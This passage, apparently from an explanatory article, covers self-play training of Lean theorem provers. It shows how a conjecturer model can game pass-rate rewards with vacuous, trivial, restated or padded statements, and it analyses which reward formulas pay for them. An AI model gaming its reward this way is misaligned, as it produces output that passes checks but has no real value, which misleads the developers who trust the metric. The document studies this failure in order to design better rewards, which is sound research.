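# Vacuous, trivial and restated conjectures as exploits of self-play rewards in formal mathematics

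## How a conjecturer and a prover train each other

Self-play for formal mathematics trains language models to prove theorems without relying on a fixed supply of theorems. A conjecturer writes new mathematical statements in a formal language, and a prover tries to prove them. These may be separate models or one model in two roles, and some papers call them the proposer and the solver. A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and the prover learns from the proofs that pass. The conjecturer is rewarded for statements that suit the prover's current ability, usually ones the prover can prove only occasionally.

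The method is attractive because a proof checker verifies the proofs, so no person has to grade them. The checker certifies that a proof is valid, but not that the statement was worth proving. A conjecturer can therefore earn reward with degenerate conjectures, which add nothing useful: statements with contradictory hypotheses, easy consequences of known lemmas, reworded duplicates, or statements that are difficult only because of padding.

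### Formal statements and the proof checker

A formal statement is a mathematical claim written in a language precise enough for a computer to check proofs of it. Much of the work on self-play uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Isabelle is another theorem prover. The theorem below is a lemma explained in the introductory guide *How to read Lean*, restricted here to real numbers.

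```
theorem power_below_one
    (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ)
    (ha : |a| < 1)
    (hn : n ≠ 0) :
    |a ^ n| < 1 := by
  rw [abs_pow]
  exact pow_lt_one₀ (abs_nonneg a) ha hn
```

The first line names the theorem, and the second introduces a real number *a* and a natural number *n*. The next two lines state the hypotheses that the absolute value of *a* is below 1 and that *n* is not zero, labelled `ha` and `hn` so that the proof can refer to them. The colon at the end of the fourth line separates these assumptions from the conclusion on the fifth, that *aⁿ* also has absolute value below 1. Everything after `:=` is proof, so a reader who knows the definitions behind the symbols can tell what the theorem claims without reading past that sign. In self-play, the conjecturer writes the part before `:=` and the prover writes the part after it.

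The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that describe how to build a proof (*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, chapter *Tactics*). Here `rw` rewrites the goal using the fact that |*aⁿ*| equals |*a*|*ⁿ*, and `exact` finishes the proof by citing a second fact, that a non-negative number below 1 stays below 1 when raised to a non-zero power. Other tactics do much more in one step. The tactic `ring` proves identities such as (*x*² + *xy* + *y*²)(*x* − *y*) = *x*³ − *y*³ on its own, while `simp`, `aesop` and `exact?` simplify a goal or search for a proof.

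Both facts in the example come from Mathlib, the main library of formalized mathematics for Lean. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, put its size in August 2026 at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them machine-generated, with 770 contributors. Sixty people review submissions, and 28 of them are maintainers, who can accept submissions. People therefore check Mathlib's statements in addition to the proof checker, whereas the basic form of self-play uses only the proof checker to check a conjecturer's statements.

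Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that does nothing else. Every tactic must produce a proof term, a complete derivation in Lean's underlying logic, which the kernel then checks. Lean's reference manual explains that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will reject any invalid derivation it produces.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, given the definitions and axioms in use. Acceptance does not show whether the hypotheses can ever hold, whether the theorem is new, or whether a mathematician would care about it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The strictest procedure it describes uses a tool called comparator, which builds a suspect proof in an isolated environment,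 replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in a file that a trusted person wrote. This procedure still assumes that the trusted file contains no errors or misleading statements. Self-play has no such file, because the conjecturer writes the statements. The same gap exists on a smaller scale in ordinary mathematics. Rothgang points out that a referee who receives a paper with fully certified proofs would still have to review the definitions.

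### One round of self-play

Each round begins with a prompt for the conjecturer. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) give it a theorem the prover has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in the proof, and ask for a new, related statement. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) give it a problem the prover has not yet solved and ask for a simpler one that might help with it.

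The prover then writes several independent proofs of each new statement. Call the number of attempts *K*; Bailey and colleagues use 8. It also keeps working on the human-supplied problems, so that each round mixes old statements with new ones. The proof checker returns 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and the average of these verdicts is the statement's pass rate:

pass rate of *c* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *K*

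where *c* is the conjecture and *v*ᵢ is the verdict on the *i*-th attempt. Two accepted proofs out of eight give a pass rate of 0.25.

The pass rate estimates what *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) defines as the success rate, the probability that the prover produces a correct proof of the statement. With eight attempts the estimate is rough. If the prover would succeed one time in twenty, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time, and the statement then has the same pass rate as a false one, zero. The pass rate also depends on the prover as well as the statement, so the same statement can have a pass rate of 0.1 in one week of training and 0.9 in the next.

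Both models train at the end of the round. The prover trains on its accepted proofs, usually leaving out proofs of statements it already proves most of the time. Dong and Ma keep a proof only if the statement's pass rate is below one half, and Bailey and colleagues use the same limit. The conjecturer trains on the statements it wrote, with a reward that depends on their pass rates through a formula that differs between systems. It gets no reward for a statement with no accepted proof, which may be false or far too hard, and little or none for one that the prover almost always proves, since the prover has little left to learn from it. The reward goes to statements in between, more often the harder ones. Dong and Ma, for instance, select conjectures with a pass rate above zero and no higher than one quarter.

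The loop is supposed to work as a curriculum that nobody has to plan in advance. As the prover improves, its pass rates on familiar kinds of statement rise until the conjecturer is no longer rewarded for proposing them and has to find harder ones.

The term self-play comes from games such as Go, in which two players have opposed interests, so a worthless move by one helps the other. Chen and Li note that a prover and a conjecturer have different but cooperative roles, which makes the comparison with Go imperfect. If the conjecturer writes a worthless statement that the prover can sometimes prove, both models receive a reward, and neither would earn more by exposing it.

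### Why laboratories want the loop

The older method, expert iteration, alternates between sampling proofs of a fixed set of statements and training on the correct ones. It is limited by the supply of human-written statements, which is small by the standards of language-model training. LeanWorkbook, the main collection that Dong and Ma use, has about 89,000 statements after duplicates are removed. Expert iteration also slows because the prover learns least from the statements that remain unproved after a few rounds, since a failed proof gives it nothing to imitate.

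Dong and Ma cite an earlier effort by Wu and colleagues in which 98.5% of the computing power spent on sampling proofs yielded no successful proof. In their own experiments with Isabelle, a model that had proved around 11.4% of LeanWorkbook generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining statements, and only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. In the self-play runs, by contrast, the prover succeeded on at least 47% of the conjectures, because the conjecturer had learned to write statements the prover could handle. Dong and Ma also argue that a fixed set of problems limits what a model can learn, since a prover is unlikely to pick up college-level techniques from high-school exercises.

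Self-play improved results. After generating roughly 241 million proofs and 3.6 million conjectures in Lean, Dong and Ma's model had proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook statements. The previous best, 13.2%, came from another team's expert iteration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conjecturer. But Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from several of their own checkpoints and found that self-play scaled better. Bailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds on 3,323 target problems, after which it had solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The larger model had not had this training. The gain depends partly on a third role in their method, a language model that judges the conjectures. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2026) describes a related training procedure that generates synthetic questions of increasing difficulty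 when progress on human questions levels off.

In Chen and Li's theoretical model, all theorems form a graph in which an edge joins two theorems if every prover of the kind under study has nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on what the conjecturer finds. If the graph is well connected and training generalizes as they assume, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. But they add that this number is not a sufficient objective, because a prover could increase it indefinitely with ever more complicated arithmetic problems that share the same few ideas.

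### Specification gaming

This worry is an instance of specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means earning the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. It requires no intention to deceive. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned reward before, so if worthless statements earned it, the model will write more of them. Bailey and colleagues argue that in long runs, even with Lean checking every proof, the conjecturer learns to hack its reward and drifts towards artificially complex problems that do not help the prover with the problems the designers care about.

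A reward based on formal proof can be gamed, but the prover has little room to do so. In many other settings, a model can earn reward by persuading a human judge with a confident but wrong answer, or by passing a weak set of tests. Here, the kernel accepts only valid proofs and the prover doesn't choose the statement, so it can earn the reward only by finding a valid proof of the statement it was given.

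The conjecturer's reward depends on the same reliable proof checks as the prover's, but the conjecturer writes the statements being proved. Suppose it replaces the hypothesis |*a*| < 1 in the theorem above with |*a*| < 0, which no real number satisfies. The kernel will accept a proof of the old conclusion and also a proof that |*aⁿ*| is greater than 1,000, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. Both proofs are correct, but neither gives any information about powers of real numbers. Whether the conjecturer is rewarded for such a statement depends only on how often the prover finds the contradiction.

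The designers want a prover that improves on theorems of interest, and they use the pass rate as a proxy for that. At a pass rate of 0.25, the prover fails about three attempts in four. It may fail because the statement needs an idea that it has only partly learned, or because the statement is too long and cluttered for it to handle. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that, in self-play generally, a verifier checks whether a solution is correct but not how much the task would help the solver, and that tasks with equal success rates can differ in their value for training. Even a perfect verifier would not remove this difference between success rate and training value, because checking errors do not cause it.

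Gaming the choice of statement is different from cheating inside the proof, where a prover alters the theorem it was given or adds its own axiom. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) addresses cheating inside the proof with separate checks that compare the submitted code with the original statement.

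## What makes a proved statement vacuous, trivial or a restatement

Most theorems have the form "for all *x*, *H*(*x*) implies *C*(*x*)", where *x* stands for all the variables, *H* for the hypotheses and *C* for the conclusion. In the theorem `power_below_one` above, *x* is the pair (*a*, *n*), *H* is the condition that |*a*| < 1 and *n* ≠ 0, and *C* is |*aⁿ*| < 1.

### Contradictory hypotheses

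A statement is vacuous when no *x* satisfies *H*. It is then true for every choice of *C*, as with the hypothesis |*a*| < 0 above. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of the problem collections that researchers use to test provers, give the example of an integer that is both negative and positive. With a conclusion filled in, it becomes:

```
theorem vacuous_example (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) :
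    x ^ 2 = 7 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which can be proved only if the hypotheses contradict each other. Then `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, finds the contradiction, so the proof doesn't use the original conclusion.

Other contradictions are harder to see. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite word over a two-letter alphabet with minimal period *N*, where *N* is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive *n*. To express that *N* is minimal, the formal statement assumed that no natural number below *N* is a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, which is below *N* and is a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The assumption is therefore false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that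 derives `False` in this way, without using any combinatorics. A later version corrects the statement.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a contradiction that depends on nontrivial mathematics. They were translating a reference work on special functions into Lean, including a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function of a complex variable, in the region where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The reference work lists these zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them by increasing real part. No such list exists, because it would have to begin with the smallest real part, and there is none. Zeros far from the origin come arbitrarily close to the real axis, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero, so some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Every language-model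 judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the statement as a faithful translation.

All three statements are vacuous, because the definition depends only on whether any *x* satisfies *H*. They differ in how much mathematics a prover needs to exploit them. The CombiBench and Fresnel statements are faulty translations of existing mathematics. They show that contradictory hypotheses can survive review, but they are not evidence of what a conjecturer writes after training on rewards.

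### Trivial statements

A statement is trivial when automatic search proves it from the library within a small, stated budget. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contains a minimal example:

```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

Plenty of numbers satisfy the hypothesis, so the statement is not vacuous, but its proof only turns an equation round.

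Whether a statement is judged trivial depends on the proof search used to test it. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a program that checks whether theorems are new. To test for triviality, it runs six tactics on the formal statement, five of them for up to 10 seconds each and `aesop` for up to 30. Porto stresses that the result depends on the formal statement, tactic and budget, and is not a fixed property of the theorem. In one run, `aesop` proved that the sum of four even numbers is even. In earlier runs, with a more complicated formal version of the same fact, it exceeded its budget more than tenfold. None of the tactics proved that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², which needs induction.

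The tactic `norm_num` proves that √2 is irrational because it has a built-in shortcut for that case. Porto treats this as a false alarm and switches the tactic off for statements about irrationality. That decision requires a judgment about which theorems should count, which the budget doesn't determine.

Whether a statement is trivial also depends on the library. When Porto formalized Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, both reduced to citing the same Mathlib lemma. A search that can cite any lemma would prove the statement at once, but the six tactics failed to prove it.

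Some trivial statements have an empty conclusion. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists translations that conclude only `True`, or only that there exists an *x* with *x* = *x*. DeepSeek-R1, one of the translating models, produced 85 statements that conclude only `True`. *Lean-GAP* calls these statements vacuous, but they are trivial under the definitions here, because the fault is in the conclusion and the hypotheses may be satisfiable.

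### Accidents of Lean's conventions

A statement can also become trivial or vacuous by accident. Functions in Lean return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs for which ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Dividing a real number by zero gives 0, the square root of a negative real number is 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so that 2 − 3 = 0. The following statement depends on the rule for subtraction:

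```
theorem truncated (a b : ℕ) (h : a < b) :
    (a - b) * (a ^ 7 + b ^ 5 + 1) = 0 := by
  rw [Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le h.le, Nat.zero_mul]
```

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the second factor is 128 + 243 + 1 = 372, so over the integers the product would be −372 and the statement would be false. Over the natural numbers, *a* − *b* is 0 whenever *a* < *b*, so the product is 0 whatever the second factor is. The proof replaces *a* − *b* with 0, then simplifies the product to 0.

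A convention can make a hypothesis contradictory, as in one problem from the collection FormalMATH. The problem gives a sequence in which, for every positive *n*, the terms *a_d* over all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ, and the goal is to prove that *n* divides *aₙ*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version omits the condition that *n* is positive. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so when *n* = 0 the sum is 0, but the hypothesis says it equals 2⁰, which is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, which makes the Lean statement vacuous.

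Their automatic checks flagged 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 possible truncated subtractions across 13 versions of five collections. A flag means only that the check could not rule the problem out, and the versions overlap, so these totals are not counts of distinct errors.

### Restatements

A restatement follows from an earlier statement with little work. Each theorem below restates `power_below_one`, and each proof does little more than cite it.

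```
theorem renamed (x : ℝ) (k : ℕ) (hx : |x| < 1) (hk : k ≠ 0) :
    |x ^ k| < 1 := power_below_one x k hx hk

theorem instantiated (a : ℝ) (ha : |a| < 1) :
    |a ^ 2| < 1 := power_below_one a 2 ha two_ne_zero

theorem weakened (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ) (ha : |a| < 1) (hn : n ≠ 0) :
    |a ^ n| ≤ 1 := (power_below_one a n ha hn).le

theorem reworded (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≠ 0) (h : 1 ≤ |a ^ n|) :
    1 ≤ |a| := not_lt.mp fun ha =>
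      absurd h (not_le.mpr (power_below_one a n ha hn))
```

The theorem `renamed` changes only the names of variables, which Lean ignores when it compares statements. In `instantiated`, the exponent *n* becomes 2. The conclusion of `weakened` is "at most 1" instead of "less than 1". Strengthening a hypothesis, for example to |*a*| < 1/2, also weakens a theorem. The theorem `reworded` is the contrapositive: if |*aⁿ*| is at least 1, then so is |*a*|.

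The original statement follows from a renamed or reworded version, but not from an instantiated or weakened one, which loses part of its content. Porto's program uses a language model to classify a possible match in the literature as equivalent, a generalization, a specialization or different. It reports equivalent statements as known but leaves generalizations and specializations for a person to review.

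Proving that a reworded statement is equivalent to the original can take substantial work. ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, originally defined a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, and a later version uses Mathlib's own definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that mathematicians move freely between the two definitions, but in Lean someone must first prove them equivalent. How easily the newer problem follows from the older one therefore depends on whether the library already contains that proof.

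The categories also overlap. Porto wrote "if *n* is even, then *n* + 0 is even" to test whether the program would recognize a reworded tautology, but `norm_num` proved it during the triviality test, before the program made any comparison.

### Padding

A padded conjecture is long or hard because of clauses that carry no idea:

```
theorem padded (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ) (ha : |a| < 1) (hn : n ≠ 0) :
    (|a ^ n| < 1 ∨ a ^ 3 + a = 40) ∧ (a = a + 0 ∨ n = 17) :=
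  ⟨Or.inl (power_below_one a n ha hn), Or.inl (add_zero a).symm⟩
```

The symbols ∨ and ∧ mean "or" and "and". The proof establishes only the left alternative in each bracket. The padded theorem follows in a few routine steps from a shorter version whose conclusion is just |*aⁿ*| < 1.

Automatic search may still recognize a restatement with a little padding. With enough padding, the statement can exceed the search budget and become difficult for the prover too, although every part is easy. Suppose a conclusion joins twenty routine clauses with "and", and the prover proves each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole proof in about 12% of attempts, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

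### Why logic alone cannot draw the line

An obvious definition of a restatement would be a statement logically equivalent to a known theorem. That definition would condemn every theorem. Suppose *A* and *B* both have proofs. To show that *A* implies *B*, ignore *A* and give the proof of *B*. The other direction works the same way:

```
theorem all_equivalent (A B : Prop) (p : A) (q : B) : A ↔ B :=
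  ⟨fun _ => q, fun _ => p⟩
```

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* > 2. The theorem now has a proof in Lean, so Lean also proves that it is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Any theory that proves both statements also proves that they are equivalent.

The Riemann Hypothesis illustrates what this kind of equivalence leaves out. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of a complex variable. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, gives a well-known equivalent form about prime numbers:

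π(*x*) = Li(*x*) + *O*(√*x* log *x*)

Here π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, Li(*x*) is an integral that approximates it, and the last term bounds the error by a constant multiple of √*x* log *x*. Mathematicians established this equivalence long before anyone had proved either side. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is now also provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, but showing this requires its 17-million-line proof, while the argument linking it to the error bound requires no proof of either side.

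Reverse mathematics avoids the collapse by comparing theorems over a weak theory that proves neither of them. But theorems with very different content can still be equivalent over such a theory, so this equivalence is not a usable definition of restatement. For example, over the usual weak base theory, the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence is equivalent to the theorem that every non-zero countable commutative ring has a maximal ideal.

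A workable definition of restatement has to refer to effort. Given a library, a proof method and a budget *b*, *B* restates *A* if the method can prove *B* within *b* when *A* is in the library but not when *A* is missing. Without the second condition, a trivial statement would restate everything, because the method can prove it without using *A*. If *A* yields *B* within the budget and *B* yields *C* within the budget, getting from *A* to *C* may take twice the budget. Long proofs consist of short steps, so a chain of restatements can lead from an elementary lemma to a deep theorem. The budget is therefore a practical cut-off, and with a larger one, more statements will count as trivial or restated.

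The edges in Chen and Li's graph of theorems represent a different relative notion. They depend on the theorems having similar success rates and do not require one theorem to help prove the other. If no prover under study can prove either of two unrelated theorems, both have a success rate of 0, so the graph may join them.

### Why no algorithm recognizes every contradiction

A computer can always check whether a statement is trivial relative to a search budget by running the search until the budget runs out. The definition of vacuity includes no such budget, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is vacuous.

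No algorithm can recognize every vacuous conjecture. A conjecture whose only hypothesis is an equation *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0, where *p* is a polynomial with integer coefficients and the unknowns are integers, is vacuous exactly when the equation has no integer solution. An algorithm that recognized every vacuous conjecture would therefore determine which of these equations have solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no algorithm can do this.

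Search still settles many cases. One program could try all possible integer values for the unknowns while another tries all possible Lean proofs of `False` from the hypothesis. The first eventually finds a solution if one exists, and the second eventually finds a refutation if Lean has one. Assuming that Lean proves nothing false, there must be equations for which neither program ever stops, since otherwise running both would decide every case, which no algorithm can do. A conjecture built on such an equation is vacuous, but no prover can exploit the contradiction, because Lean has no proof of it. In practice, self-play is exposed only to contradictions the prover can find. Many of these belong to restricted areas, such as linear arithmetic on integers, where algorithms do decide every case.

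### Worthwhile theorems that fit the definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem can take the form of a list of hypotheses that imply `False`:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h : a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n) : False
```

No numbers satisfy these hypotheses, so the statement is vacuous by the definition above, yet it is one of the deepest theorems in number theory. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) describes how centuries of failed attempts to explain it produced entire branches of mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which announced the first complete proof in Lean. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the Lean proof over 11 days, and the company's technical report adds that people wrote only one line of the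 Lean code, the statement of the theorem. Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the Lean proof at 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It quotes Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, as accepting that the proof rests only on the axioms of mathematics.

The same claim can be stated with or without `False` as its conclusion, so rejecting every statement that ends in `False` would not separate Fermat's theorem from junk. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (2024) proves a special case whose conclusion is *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* ≠ *cᵖ*. In Lean, *u* ≠ *v* is shorthand for "*u* = *v* implies `False`", so moving the equation *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* into the hypotheses gives an equivalent statement that ends in `False`.

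The important difference between conjectures with contradictory hypotheses is whether the contradiction is the claim. Fermat's theorem is the claim that its hypotheses cannot all hold. In the example of the integer that is both negative and positive, the stated claim is that *x*² = 7, which plays no part in the proof. When a conjecture has contradictory hypotheses, one remedy is to replace its conclusion with `False` and judge the result as a claim of impossibility. The integer example then becomes the trivial claim that no integer is both negative and positive. The Fresnel statement becomes a modest but genuine fact about how the zeros can be ordered, and Fermat's theorem is unchanged. The result must still be judged by how hard the contradiction is to prove, which again depends on a library, a method and a budget.

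Easy lemmas can also be worth including in a library, because they can shorten later proofs. Porto cites an analysis by Li and colleagues of 308,129 declarations in Mathlib. The second most cited is `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result about division with remainders, is not in the top hundred. Porto takes this as evidence that citation counts measure how widespread a lemma is, not how much mathematics it contains. It also shows that a fact with no difficulty can be indispensable.

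A reformulation can also be useful after the original statement has been proved. The Riemann Hypothesis, stated in terms of zeros, suits the methods of complex analysis. The equivalent error bound limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value, and someone who needs that estimate can cite the bound directly without deriving it again from the zeros.

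## Which rewards pay for degenerate conjectures

No reward formula directly tests whether a conjecture is vacuous, trivial or restated. A formula can use only what the training loop records about a conjecture, mainly whether the checker accepted a proof, how many attempts succeeded, and whether the same statement appeared before. How the formula uses these records determines which degenerate conjectures earn reward.

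### A fixed reward for every new theorem

The simplest rule pays the same amount for every new theorem. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *ATG*, used it with Metamath, a proof language whose one basic operation is substitution into earlier theorems. Their system has no separate conjecturer and prover. A tree search, guided by a trained network, repeatedly chooses an axiom, an earlier theorem or a hypothesis to apply, and the statement is whatever the finished proof establishes. The reward *R* is:

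*R* = 1 if the search ends in a new theorem, and 0 otherwise

Lin and colleagues write that Metamath's rules determine whether a theorem is new, but do not define "new" further. On a literal reading, any proved statement counts as new if its text is not already in the library.

The search found a theorem that concludes χ from the hypotheses φ, φ → ψ and ψ → χ. Its proof applies modus ponens twice. Metamath's human-written library contains the same theorem. Adding a fourth hypothesis, χ → θ, would give another new theorem, provable with one more application of modus ponens. The search could continue this way up to its limit of 32 proof steps, with a reward of 1 each time.

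The rule also rewards vacuous theorems. If the hypotheses include both φ and ¬φ, every formula follows from them, so each formula yields a new theorem. Lin and colleagues sample hypotheses at random from existing proofs, and they list automatically generating non-contradictory hypotheses as an unsolved problem. They do not report how many generated theorems have contradictory hypotheses, so this exploit is possible under their rule but not documented.

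The trained search produced 35,798 theorems on the largest of three test sets, and 0.77% of them matched a theorem in the human library. On the other two sets, the shares were 1.18% and 1.85%. A method that extracted recurring fragments from human proofs produced 697 theorems on the largest set, and 47% of them matched.

The generated theorems were useful even though they matched the human library poorly. On the middle test set, each of the 30,184 generated theorems was useful in proving at least one test problem, although about three-quarters were useful in only one or two. Adding generated theorems to the training data of a prover called Holophrasm raised its success rate from 20.48% to 23.79%. Some of this usefulness may come from a second selection step. The reward for newness guides the search, but Lin and colleagues then choose from each round of searches the theorem that most shortens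 the proofs of a set of training problems, and add it to the library.

### Selection by proof success

A loop can also favour some theorems without an explicit reward, by keeping whatever it proves. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) compares two such loops. Both use OpenAI's o3 without training it, and add the theorems proved so far to its prompt. In the joint loop, o3 writes a statement and its proof together. In the two-step loop, it writes the statement first and then tries up to *N* times to prove it.

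Let *s*(*T*) be the probability that the model writes the statement *T*, and *r*(*T*) the probability that one attempt to prove *T* succeeds. The joint loop yields *T* when the model writes *T* and the accompanying proof is correct, so the probability is the product:

joint loop: *s*(*T*) · *r*(*T*)

In the two-step loop, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *r*(*T*). If the attempts are independent, all *N* fail with probability (1 − *r*(*T*))ᴺ, and at least one succeeds otherwise. Hence:

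two-step loop: *s*(*T*) · (1 − (1 − *r*(*T*))ᴺ)

If *N* = 16 and the model is equally likely to write an easy statement with *r* = 0.9 and a hard one with *r* = 0.05, the joint loop yields the easy statement 18 times as often as the hard one. In the two-step loop, the hard statement passes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, about 0.56, and the easy one almost always passes, so the ratio falls to about 1.8.

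The extra attempts have a cost. The loop makes the *k*-th attempt only if the first *k* − 1 have failed, so the expected number of attempts is:

1 + (1 − *r*) + … + (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ) / *r*

This comes to 1.1 attempts for the easy statement, 11.2 for the hard one, and the full 16 for a false one. The two-step loop should therefore find fewer theorems for the same work. Kasaura and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of attempts, the two-step loop is still more likely than the joint loop to find a particular theorem if that theorem needs more attempts than the average statement the model writes.

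Kasaura and colleagues used three notions from topology that Mathlib does not include, and removed the usual names so that o3 could not rely on what it remembered about them. One notion is the α-open set, which is contained in the interior of the closure of its own interior. The target was the theorem that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open. Each loop ran 20 times with a budget of 14 million tokens per run. The joint loop produced an average of 328 theorems per run and never found the target. The two-step loop averaged 106 theorems and found the target in 5 of its 20 runs. They report *p* = 0.024 from Fisher's exact test, which is the one-sided value; the two-sided value is 0.047.

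The direction of the result agrees with the formulas, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect they describe. Both loops allowed up to 16 tries, so the joint loop was not limited to one. The tries were also not independent, because both loops returned Lean's error messages between tries. The two-step loop also uses `exact?` to reject statements that existing theorems already prove, but Kasaura and colleagues describe no such check for the joint loop.

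The theorems in the prompt also mattered. When o3 had the library that preceded the discovery of the target, it proved the target again in 7 of 80 attempts, compared with none of 80 without that library. In a further comparison, where both loops were given only the definitions, the joint loop produced 941 theorems and the two-step loop 309, with longer proofs in the two-step loop, as the formulas predict. Neither loop found the target.

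The formulas imply that the joint loop favours whatever is easiest to prove, including statements with openly contradictory hypotheses and instances of known lemmas. More attempts weaken this preference but don't reverse it. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 for every provable statement, so the output approaches the mix of provable statements that the model already tended to generate. A vacuous statement and a sound theorem benefit equally if both have *r* = 0.05.

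Training would compound the bias toward easy statements. Suppose someone repeatedly retrained the joint loop's model to reproduce the theorems it had just output, and the success probabilities stayed the same. Each round would multiply *s*(*T*) by *r*(*T*) and by a factor that is the same for every statement. After three rounds, the model would write the easy statement 18³ = 5,832 times as often as the hard one.

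### Rewards for a low pass rate

Self-play systems counter this drift by paying for statements that the prover proves only occasionally. Dong and Ma sample 32 proofs of each conjecture and select it for training the conjecturer if it meets two conditions:

0 < pass rate ≤ 1/4, and an accepted proof uses the seed lemma

The window corresponds to between one and eight accepted proofs. The seed lemma is the one in the conjecturer's prompt.

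The estimate from 32 samples filters out easy statements fairly well. A statement that the prover proves half the time has about one chance in 290 of falling inside the window. One that it proves once in a hundred attempts still falls inside about 27% of the time.

After filtering out artificially complicated statements, Dong and Ma weight each selected conjecture in training by its similarity to the problems that the prover has not yet proved. Each unproved problem's share of the weight goes to the conjecture with the most similar internal representation in the model. A conjecture stops receiving weight once it has more than three times the average. The weighting keeps the conjectures spread over several topics, but a degenerate conjecture can still receive a large weight if it resembles an unproved problem.

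Bailey and colleagues use 8 proof attempts and a graded reward. If *s* is now the observed pass rate of a conjecture, the difficulty part of the reward is:

*R* = 1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* = 0 or the conjecture is among the easiest 30% of its batch

They multiply this by a score from the Guide, the language model that judges the conjectures, and rescale the products so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest 1. The cut at 30% is relative, so whether a conjecture of a given difficulty passes it depends on the other conjectures in the batch.

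The largest possible value of *R* is 7/8, for a conjecture with exactly one accepted proof. But a conjecture as hard as that often has no accepted proof in eight attempts and then earns nothing. Let *p* be the true probability that one attempt succeeds. If the formula paid 1 − *s* in every case, the average payment would be 1 − *p*. It withholds a payment of 1 when all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. Before the 30% cut, the expected value is therefore:

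expected *R* = 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)⁸

This expression reaches its maximum of about 0.65 at *p* ≈ 0.26, so conjectures that the prover proves about a quarter of the time earn the highest average reward.

### Four conjectures compared

Consider how three of these rules treat four conjectures. The first is an open contradiction, such as the integer that is both negative and positive, which the prover proves in all 32 of 32 attempts. The second is a hidden contradiction, which it proves in 3 of 32:

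```
theorem hidden (a b c : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 < a * b + b * c + c * a) :
    a ^ 3 + b < c := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

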